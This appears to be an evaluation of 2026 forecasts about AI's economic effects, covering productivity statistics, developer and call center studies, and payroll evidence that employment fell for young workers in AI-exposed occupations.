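Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, date the rise in US productivity above its pre-pandemic trend to late 2022, when ChatGPT came out but few companies were using AI. Even in early 2024, under 6% of US firms reported recent use, a share that more than tripled to about 18% by the end of 2025. The few firms using AI in late 2022 are unlikely to have raised productivity across the whole country.

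Cakir Melek and Miller also found that productivity tended to grow faster in industries that had adopted more AI, as one would expect if AI were helping. However, a small set of industries produced most of the national gain, and differences in AI adoption explained little of it.

Another Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), groups industries by their AI exposure. It found that productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, than in less exposed groups, such as construction and hospitality. But the trend in each group had stayed fairly steady over time. If AI were behind the difference, the gap in growth should have widened as companies adopted it.

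The information sector is the one exception. In October, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reported that productivity there had grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software publishers, so this fits Landay's exception for programming. The growth coincided with the arrival of generative AI but could have other causes.

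Carollo and colleagues completed most of their analysis in June 2026, although they mention the Navier–Stokes proof from September. Their paper therefore can't cover what companies did with Claude Fable 5, which had only just come out, or with GPT-6 Astra. The researchers expect AI to eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

### What companies say

Survey estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The AI Index relies on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 88% of respondents said in 2025 that their organization used AI in at least one business function. The Census Bureau's figure for the same year was about 18%. According to a Federal Reserve comparison described by TechInformed, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

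These figures can all be right because they count different things. Suppose a town has ten companies. One employs 910 people and uses AI, and the other nine employ ten people each and don't use it. Then 10% of the companies use AI and 91% of the workers are at a company that uses it, though some of those workers may never use it themselves.

Part of the recent rise in reported AI adoption probably comes from a change in the survey question. The Census Bureau asks whether a firm has used AI in the past two weeks. It used to ask about use in "the production of goods and services" and now asks about "any business function", according to Advisor Perspectives' *The Productivity Boom Has Arrived. AI May Not Be the Reason* (2026). A furniture maker whose accountant uses a chatbot might have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

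*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), the survey most directly relevant to Landay's prediction, surveyed 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms used AI widely, but the AI Index describes their productivity gains so far as minimal. According to TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, 80% of firms reported no effect on productivity. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

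TBPN Digest objects that executives may not notice how much they get from AI, because an hour spent instructing an agent now produces much more than it did in 2023, and work that agents do overnight doesn't feel like time spent using AI. That could explain some of the zeros, but it is less convincing for a whole company, because finished work would eventually show up in its sales or costs.

A bigger problem is that Yotzov and colleagues published their paper in February 2026, so the executives were describing earlier years. Their answers show that most companies had seen no gain when Landay made his prediction, which makes them a baseline for judging 2026 but not evidence of what happened that year.

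Later evidence suggests that companies have become more positive. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports a survey of executives at typical American firms. It also found that adoption was widespread but shallow, yet the executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The gains seemed to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. The measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived.

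In July, the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on earnings calls. Executives have good reasons to sound optimistic on those calls, so the trend is weak evidence of real gains. But Landay predicted what companies would say, and the calls are good evidence against that prediction.

In McKinsey survey results reported in the AI Index, 64% of respondents whose organizations regularly used AI said it had improved innovation. Only 36% said it had improved profits, and another 36% said it had made no difference to profits. Claims about innovation are harder to check than claims about profits, which appear in company accounts.

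### How many projects fail

The best-known failure rate for AI projects, 95%, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences. The sample is small, and leaders who answer surveys at conferences may not be typical.

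Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as a success if users or executives credited it with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They reported that 60% of organizations had looked into an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The remaining 95% includes the many organizations that never started a project. Of those that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20) and 75% failed, though some of the failed pilots may simply have needed more time. Many more organizations, about 40%, put general chatbots into use.

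This study came out before the outlook, so it can't confirm a forecast for 2026. At most, it shows that "a lot of failed AI projects" was a safe prediction. To find out whether 2026 was worse, someone would have to repeat the study with the same definition of success.

The AI Index has figures on how far companies get with AI projects. In most business functions, a majority of McKinsey's respondents said in 2025 that their organization did not use AI agents at all, and the share using them at scale was below 10% in nearly every function. The technology industry was ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering. These figures don't measure failure directly, because a company that doesn't use agents at scale may still be experimenting, or may have dropped an experiment after a month and lost very little.

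### Programming

Programming was one of Landay's two exceptions, and researchers have studied it more closely than any other kind of work. The AI Index lists several studies of what happens when workers get an AI tool:

| Workers | What the researchers measured | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support agents | Issues resolved per hour | 14–15% more |
| Software developers using GitHub Copilot | Completed pull requests (proposed changes to code) | 26% more |
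| Marketing teams | Advertising output per worker | 50% more |
| Accountants | Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Engineers learning a new software library | Speed | No significant change |
| Experienced open-source developers | Speed | 19% slower |

METR ran the study in the last row from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had decided for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easy tasks, which would have made it look better than it is. The tasks took longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

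Any survey that asks people how much time AI saves them could contain the same mistake. A developer may remember that the AI wrote a function in ten seconds but forget the half hour spent correcting it. Still, the trial covered only 16 developers, who knew their code very well and used AI from early 2025.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and this time the developers were probably faster. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The estimates range from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

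Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust these results. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. If AI saved half of all developers 40% of their time and the others none, the average saving would be 20%, but a trial that most of the first group refused to join would find a much smaller one. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. The researchers also could not reliably measure the time of developers who ran several agents at once.

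*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) breaks down the same data by task and developer. The average speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot, and 25% for the developer who benefited most. So developers had some idea of where AI would help, even though METR's first group misjudged its overall effect.

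Company figures are much larger. According to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September 2026, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

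But more code does not mean more output, because customers pay for software that works, regardless of its length. One program can do in 200 lines what another does in 2,000, and the shorter one is usually easier to maintain, so developers sometimes improve a program by deleting code. AI also makes code so easy to produce that engineers may generate tests, experiments and discarded versions they would never have written by hand, some of which are useful.

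METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up research and development there. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. This doubling is a large effect, but far smaller than a 45-fold increase.

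The estimate of a doubling is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic also differs from most companies because its engineers build the tool they use.

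Chen and Stratton (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* that coding assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but that the increase in finished software was smaller. They used records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes and calendar entries. Because the firms adopted AI coding tools at different times, they could compare changes at firms that had just adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet done so.

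With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which another engineer checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes. AI had moved some of the work from the person writing the code to the reviewer.

Even without this problem, faster coding would have a limited effect, because coding makes up only 25% to 35% of software development by Dubach's (2026) estimate. The rest includes planning, testing and review. If a project needs 100 hours, 30 of them for coding, and AI doubles the speed of coding, the project takes 85 hours, and the team can finish about 18% more projects in the same time. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the project would still take 70 hours. If AI doubles the speed of coding but review takes ten hours longer because there is more code to check, the team saves five hours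 instead of 15.

### Call centers

Call centers are a better test in one respect, because resolving a customer's problem is much closer to real output than writing a line of code. The 14% to 15% gain in the table comes from a study by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of support agents who used an AI assistant in their conversations with customers. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, at 30% to 35%. Good suggestions can help a new agent give answers that experts already know and that would otherwise take months to learn.

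Companies tend to report how many customer service conversations AI handles, a measure with some of the same problems as lines of code. A conversation can end because the chatbot solved the problem or because the customer gave up. If the customer calls back the next day, one problem counts as two conversations. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company started hiring people for customer service again.

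Landay was right that both fields show gains, but his list of exceptions was probably too short, since the studies of marketing and accounting found larger gains than the call center study. These results cover particular tasks and tools, so they don't show that whole marketing departments or accounting firms became 50% more productive.

### Why large gains barely move the national figure

Economists often use a simple approximation to get from one activity to the whole economy:

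gain in national productivity ≈ activity's share of the economy × cost saving in that activity

In *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, a September working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026) sought to estimate how much AI affects the economy through software engineering. A calculation with invented round numbers shows why this effect can be small. If software engineering makes up 2% of the economy and AI cuts the cost of producing software by 30%, the national gain is 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%. Spread over three years, that gain adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. American productivity growth in 2025 was 1.3 points above its earlier average, so even this large saving would explain less than a sixth of the difference.

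Productivity gains in call centers add even less to the national economy. An agent who resolves 15% more issues per hour cuts the labor cost of each issue by about 13%. If call centers make up half a percent of the economy, the national gain is less than 0.07%.

The approximation leaves out some benefits. When software gets cheaper, companies order more of it, including programs that would have been too expensive before, and those programs can make other industries more productive. AI could also speed up scientific research. The approximation works best for small changes over a short period, so it is more reliable for 2026 than for 2036.

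*AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an Economist article in The Nightly, cites a review that found average productivity gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces. If people used AI for 5% of their working hours and became 20% more productive in those hours, total output would rise by 1%. Using a similar calculation based on working hours, The Economist estimated that the effect so far had been modest.

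Estimates of AI's effect on productivity still depend heavily on the method. The AI Index lists a 2025 St. Louis Fed calculation of a 1.1% to 1.3% productivity gain, based on the time workers said they had saved. It also lists a Penn Wharton Budget Model estimate that AI contributed only 0.01 percentage points to total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and capital can't explain. Saved time raises output only if people use it for more work, and METR's first trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much time they save. The higher figure is therefore better read as an upper limit.

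Official statistics can't settle whether AI has raised productivity, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the results were less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no break from recent levels of total factor productivity.

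Forecasters disagree about the coming years for similar reasons. BMO Economics puts most private-sector estimates at 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. Anthropic estimated 1.8 points in November 2025 and lowered that to between 1.0 and 1.2 early in 2026. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu considers the tasks that current models can do and finds it "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains". Brynjolfsson sees the potential for massive gains.

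### Gains that arrive late or go uncounted

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which assesses the state of AI every five years, published its third report on 10 November 2026. Its panel of 12 experts, led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, found no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or in companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel wrote, as Constantin reported. AI100 is based at Stanford HAI, which also produced the outlook, but the panel includes researchers from other institutions.

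The conclusion about national statistics agrees with the Federal Reserve's evidence. The conclusion about companies' returns is too sweeping if it means that no company has profited, since more than a third of McKinsey's respondents reported better profits. It is more defensible if it compares the returns of companies as a whole with the enormous sums going into data centers.

The main reply is that productivity gains from a technology like generative AI come late. Baily, Byrne and colleagues argue that it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They expect it to raise productivity, but note that economies have taken a long time to absorb such technologies. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their machines and their work.

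Brynjolfsson calls the resulting pattern a J-curve because measured productivity can dip before it rises. For example, a company's 100 employees might produce goods worth $20 million a year. The company then assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, and the other 95 produce $19 million. Hours worked are the same, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The new procedures may be worth more than the lost $1 million in goods, but statisticians don't count most of that value as output. Two years later, the 100 employees produce $22 million, and productivity appears to jump, although the company gave up output earlier to achieve the increase.

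Some evidence suggests that this kind of preparation helps companies benefit from AI. A study of 12,000 European firms, reported in the AI Index, found that AI adoption had raised labor productivity by 4%, and that the gain was larger at firms that spent more on training.

The argument's weakness is that it fits almost any disappointing result. If productivity stays flat in 2027, supporters can say that the gains need more time, but they could have said the same about a technology that never raised productivity. Soto and colleagues suggest checking whether productivity starts to grow faster in industries highly exposed to AI than in others. By July 2026, they had not seen a clear change of that kind.

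A second reply is that official figures miss part of AI's value. Gross domestic product (GDP) mostly counts things at the price people pay, and many people use chatbots for free. In experiments described in the AI Index, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users how much money they would want to give up all generative AI for a month. The average rose from $98 in 2025 to $125 in early 2026. With 115 million users, that comes to about $172 billion a year, up from $112 billion.

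The average overstates how much the typical user values AI, though. The median was $11.40 a month, so half of the users would have given up AI for that much or less, and a minority who value it very highly account for most of the total. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Even at face value, $172 billion is a little over half a percent of the American economy. GDP doesn't count this real benefit, but it is too small to make a modest effect transformative. It also goes to users, so it would not show up in companies' productivity.

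Neither reply contradicts Landay, who said that AI had not raised productivity *yet*. If gains come only after years of reorganization, most companies should still be waiting for them in 2026.

### Verdicts

Landay's prediction about productivity was partly right. As he expected, gains outside a few kinds of work were hard to find in national and industry data, and surveys suggest that most companies still use AI too little to change much. He also expected more companies to say that they had seen no gain, but no survey repeated the same question often enough to show such a rise, and companies gave AI more credit for productivity on earnings calls.

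His prediction about failed projects can't be confirmed or refuted. Many projects surely failed, but he didn't say how many would, and the 95% failure rate that people quote comes from 2025 and includes organizations that never tried a project.

As Christin expected, most of the measured gains were useful but not revolutionary, such as 15% more resolved issues in a call center or 4% more output per hour at European firms. She deserves only modest credit, because "moderate" covers a wide range and much of this evidence dates from before 2026. Anthropic is the clearest counterexample, since a doubling in the pace of progress there would be hard to call moderate.

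## Monthly data on AI and jobs

Brynjolfsson predicted in the outlook that measurement would take over from argument about what AI does to the economy. His forecast combines several claims that need separate verdicts:

- Dashboards would track AI's effects by task and occupation.
- Researchers would update them every month.
- Executives would check measures of AI exposure daily.
- Policymakers would use the data.
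- Careful measurement would replace argument.

National productivity figures are too broad to show which workers AI affects. Payroll records are available sooner and are more detailed, and the best-known of the new dashboards is based on them.

### The AI Economic Indicators

On 10 June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which Brynjolfsson directs, launched the AI Economic Indicators, a free set of online dashboards for policymakers, researchers, employers and workers. It started with three:

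- The Canaries Dashboard follows employment by occupation and age, using payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas harmed the birds before it harmed people. The researchers think that young workers in some occupations may feel AI's effects early in the same way.
- The Transformation Tracker, called the Takeoff Tracker at launch, checks 12 national statistics for signs that AI is setting off explosive growth.
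- The Adoption Monitor gathers surveys of how many people and firms use AI. The surveys disagree. One found that use of generative AI at work had fallen, while two others found it still rising toward 50%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

Brynjolfsson already had the data and the method when he made this forecast in December, because he and two colleagues had published the first version of their canaries study in August 2025. He also gains from demand for such tools, because he co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures AI for businesses. ADP supplies the data and also helps fund the lab.

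Trackers from people outside the lab are therefore better evidence for the forecast. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) uses job ads and online professional profiles to give monthly updates on enrollment, hiring, headcount, pay and the activities within jobs. It found that most of the recent change in what workers did came from changes within occupations. A dashboard that only counts bookkeepers, for example, would not show a large change in their work if their number stayed the same. The Budget Lab at Yale also runs a tracker, based on the government's monthly household survey.

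Official figures by occupation take much longer to appear. In May 2026, Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* reported on 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI, which accounted for about 10 million jobs. Employment in them fell by 0.2% from May 2024 to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Those data were a year old when they came out, whereas ADP published its June 2026 figures in July.

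The dashboards appeared and researchers update them monthly, as predicted, but they cover less than Brynjolfsson described. The lab's three launch dashboards track national productivity and jobs by occupation, but not which tasks AI has made more productive or how many new roles it has created.

### How the Canaries Dashboard works

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans, about one worker in six. The researchers keep only firms with five full years of ADP records. Otherwise, a new ADP client with 10,000 employees would look like 10,000 new jobs. This filter also excludes startups and firms that closed. At launch it left 25,000 firms, which had employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022. Each month the researchers move the five-year window forward by one month.

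They then rank more than 730 occupations by AI exposure. The scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by large language models. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, and home health aides score low. The researchers divide the ranking into five groups with equal numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. In November 2022, the most exposed fifth had 38.3% of the workers in the sample and the least exposed fifth had 6.4%, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*.

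Finally, they divide each group by age and compare each age group's employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The comparison by age matters because exposed occupations could have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. A general slump in software, for instance, should hurt developers aged 45 as well as those aged 23.

### A 19% gap for young workers

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers full-time workers at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample had risen by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

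Workers aged 22 to 25 fared differently. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If their numbers had kept pace with those in less exposed jobs, there would have been 110:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed jobs was therefore about 19% below where it would have been. It fell by 11%, and the rest of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. Headlines use the 19% figure, which is easy to mistake for the actual fall.

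Total employment for the age group fell by only roughly 2%. The two most exposed groups had about 57% of its jobs in 2022, so an 11% fall there cut the total by about 6%. The other 43% of jobs grew by 10%, which added back about 4%.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025, so it had widened by four points in less than a year. The 16% decline that *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported in November 2025 is not comparable with these figures, because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting whole firms.

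Firms shrank this group mostly by hiring less. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop in highly exposed occupations was no smaller than in the least exposed ones. A wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. Even without layoffs, an employer ends up with fewer workers under 26 if it doesn't replace all those who quit or turn 26.

Base salaries, by contrast, grew at much the same rate in more and less exposed jobs. But base salary leaves out bonuses and company shares, which are large in many exposed occupations, so some changes in pay could be missing from the data.

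How people use AI also seems to matter for employment. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a whole task (automation) or work through it with the AI (collaboration). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) of extra automation. Collaboration had no clear link with young workers' employment, but among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with about 2 points more growth.

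One possible explanation is that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience. For example, a new accountant knows the tax rules, which AI has also learned, but a senior colleague may also know which client tends to forget invoices. However, the link between textbook knowledge and slow job growth is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, which weakens the evidence for this explanation.

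Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. The drop was smaller than June's 4.3%, but July was still the 34th month of decline in a row. Employment in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months. For workers of all ages, ADP's headline changed from "contracted" in June to "rose slightly" in July, although annual growth in exposed employment moved only from −0.2% to 0.1%.

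The dashboard's October version reports men and women separately. Since ChatGPT's release, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 4.5% a year for young women and 2.5% a year for young men. Women are also more likely to work in those occupations. Over the past year, however, young women's employment fell by 3.6% in the least exposed occupations, compared with 5.4% in the most exposed, so AI exposure alone can't explain the decline.

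### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as facts about employment and warn that they don't measure AI's causal effect. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, and then adjusting for other differences between them. These are the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018:

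| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth since November 2022 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 |
| Share of job ads that offer remote or hybrid work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and college degrees together | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

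Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. They were an obvious possible cause because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. The gap also remains when the data exclude technology firms or computer occupations, and with five other measures of AI exposure.

Education is a much more serious problem, since adjusting for it halves the estimate. Something other than AI might be hurting graduates. For example, the pandemic disrupted their studies, and employers may have found them less prepared. In that case, the lower figure is closer to the truth. But AI may also be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. However, young workers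 also lost jobs in exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, which supports the case for AI.

The timing of the decline is also hard to interpret because exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic. Young workers' employment in them, relative to the least exposed occupations, peaked in mid-2020 at about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and that reversal was complete by November 2022, so it doesn't explain the other 17 points.

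AI is a poor explanation for the earliest part of that decline, because few firms used it in 2022 and 2023. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts on its dashboard that the early declines probably had other causes. With the broadest set of adjustments, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024. That timing fits an effect from AI better than a sudden drop in late 2022 would, because by 2024 the models were more capable and more firms had them.

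ADP's sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and underrepresents shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large yearly Census Bureau survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey, which is within the survey's margin of error.

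The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ sharply in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing 24.5 points *more*. A change in how the Census Bureau adjusts its survey for immigration explains part of the difference. The gap is therefore most believable for private-sector office work, and the 19% figure should not be applied to young Americans in general.

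### Studies that disagree

The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment, according to a summary of the research by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. This doesn't contradict the canaries study, which also found little effect on the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 had 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall there removes less than half a percent of all jobs:

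0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.005

A change that small, spread over more than three years, is easy to miss in national data.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) is harder to reconcile with the gap. It uses the government's household survey for June, July and August 2026, when many graduates enter the job market. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. A broader rate that includes people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed was nearly two points higher, but it did not rise significantly either.

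Both results could be right if graduates who can't find work in exposed occupations take other jobs. Someone who hoped to be a programmer and now manages a restaurant isn't counted as a young programmer or as unemployed, but may still be worse off. The household survey is also small enough that it could miss a moderate rise in unemployment.

The most direct evidence against AI as the cause comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found the same pattern by age there, but changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged its workers to use AI. If AI were replacing young workers, firms that encourage its use should be cutting young workers' jobs more than other firms. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2026), by Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger, did find this in American data.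 Junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that didn't.

Revelio Labs used Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's method of identifying adopters from their job ads but found the opposite. Senior headcount grew 31% more at adopting firms than at other firms, and junior headcount grew 6% more. Adopters were already growing faster before they adopted AI, so their growth isn't clear evidence that AI creates jobs. Revelio suggests that employers may cut junior hiring because of what they expect AI to do, whether or not they have adopted it. That would explain the Danish result but would also make the theory very hard to disprove.

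*The Broken Ladder* (2026), by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, offers a different explanation. It found that junior workers' share of hiring had fallen in jobs exposed to AI, but that remote work could account for the fall, because beginners learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home and so are less attractive to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and found that AI exposure still predicted the fall. They identified juniors by age, while Lambert and Schindler used the seniority of the role in online profiles and job ads. The disagreement probably comes from the data, but neither side has shown that its data are better. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between remote work and unemployment in 2026, which favors Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

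*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, uses government records that cover far more employers than ADP's data. It reports that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the study in support of their own, and it makes it unlikely that the pattern is limited to ADP's clients. However, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that, after adjustment, some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. Most employers also could not have reorganized their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release, when the fall began.

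Together, the studies are good evidence that employers in occupations exposed to AI are hiring fewer young people than before. AI has probably contributed, especially since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

### Fewer computer science students

Students may already be reacting to the job market. Revelio Labs, which uses online profiles to track degree subjects at selected US colleges, found that computer science enrollment has declined since peaking in 2022. The number of AI certificates is rising sharply, so some people may be learning about AI outside a degree.

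AI is a plausible reason for the decline, but enrollment figures don't record why students choose a subject, and hiring in technology also slowed after the pandemic.

Demand for programmers is stronger than one might expect from the enrollment figures. Job ads for software developers grew faster than ads for other occupations over the year to July 2026, according to research cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Those ads may be mostly for experienced developers, since Revelio found that demand in occupations exposed to AI had weakened most at junior levels.

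Most students who started a four-year degree after the 2022 peak will graduate in 2027 or later, so their choices can't explain much of the fall in young developers' employment so far. But those choices will make later data from the Canaries Dashboard harder to interpret. If the number of young developers drops again in 2028, the cause could be fewer openings or fewer graduates. Starting salaries would help to distinguish the two, because a shortage of graduates should raise them.

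### Signs of explosive growth

The Transformation Tracker is designed to detect signs of explosive economic growth, a much bigger change than a weak market for junior programmers. In this scenario, machines can replace workers so well that the economy no longer needs more people to grow. The idea draws on a 2021 paper by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, who proposed six signs of such a change and concluded that it was not near. The lab kept three of his signs and added others.

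To grade an indicator, the researchers fit a trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019. They simulate many paths for the years after 2019, assuming the indicator stayed around its 2010 level. If the latest one-year average is higher than 80% of the simulations, it counts as mild evidence of transformation, and if it is higher than 95%, it counts as strong evidence. A result in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against transformation.

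In May 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no evidence of transformation in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. By 1 July, real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) had moved from none to mild, as Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) shows:

| Evidence on 1 July | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of national income; software and research as a share of business assets |
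| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| None | Growth in output; growth in total factor productivity; growth in labor productivity; growth in energy use; capital's share of the value of electronics, counting suppliers; the highest such share in any industry |

Capital's share is the part of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. It would approach 100% if machines did nearly all the work. But it has been rising for a long time, and the grading method counts an old trend as evidence. Because the simulations stay at the 2010 level, an indicator that rose steadily until 2019 and then stopped could still get a high grade. The researchers chose this deliberately because a lasting trend toward capital is part of what they are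 looking for, but it means that "strong" evidence of transformation may have nothing to do with recent AI.

Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each of the 12 indicators would have a 20% chance of scoring mild or strong, so an average of 2.4 would do so by chance. Six scored that high, but growth in output and productivity, the measures closest to the scenario, was not unusual. The lab concludes that there is no decisive evidence of transformation.

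### Who uses the data

The prediction that executives would check such data daily has almost no evidence behind it. Maria Black, the CEO of ADP, argued in Fortune in 2026 that organizations with a clear understanding of workforce data would thrive, but her company supplies the data. The Canaries Dashboard updates once a month, so an executive who checked it every morning would usually see the same numbers. Some companies may have private dashboards that update daily, but most executives in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey had seen no effect of AI on headcount or productivity, according to SIEPR, which gives them little reason to check so often. The prediction is probably wrong about executives in general, but this evidence can't settle it.

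Policymakers have at least seen the data. Bharat Chandar, one of the study's authors, recommended the new dashboard in *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026), a set of slides dated 15 July that appears on a California Senate website. SIEPR's brief, written for policymakers, reproduces the dashboard's charts for software developers and customer service representatives. Erika McEntarfer, one of the brief's authors, ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics until August 2025.

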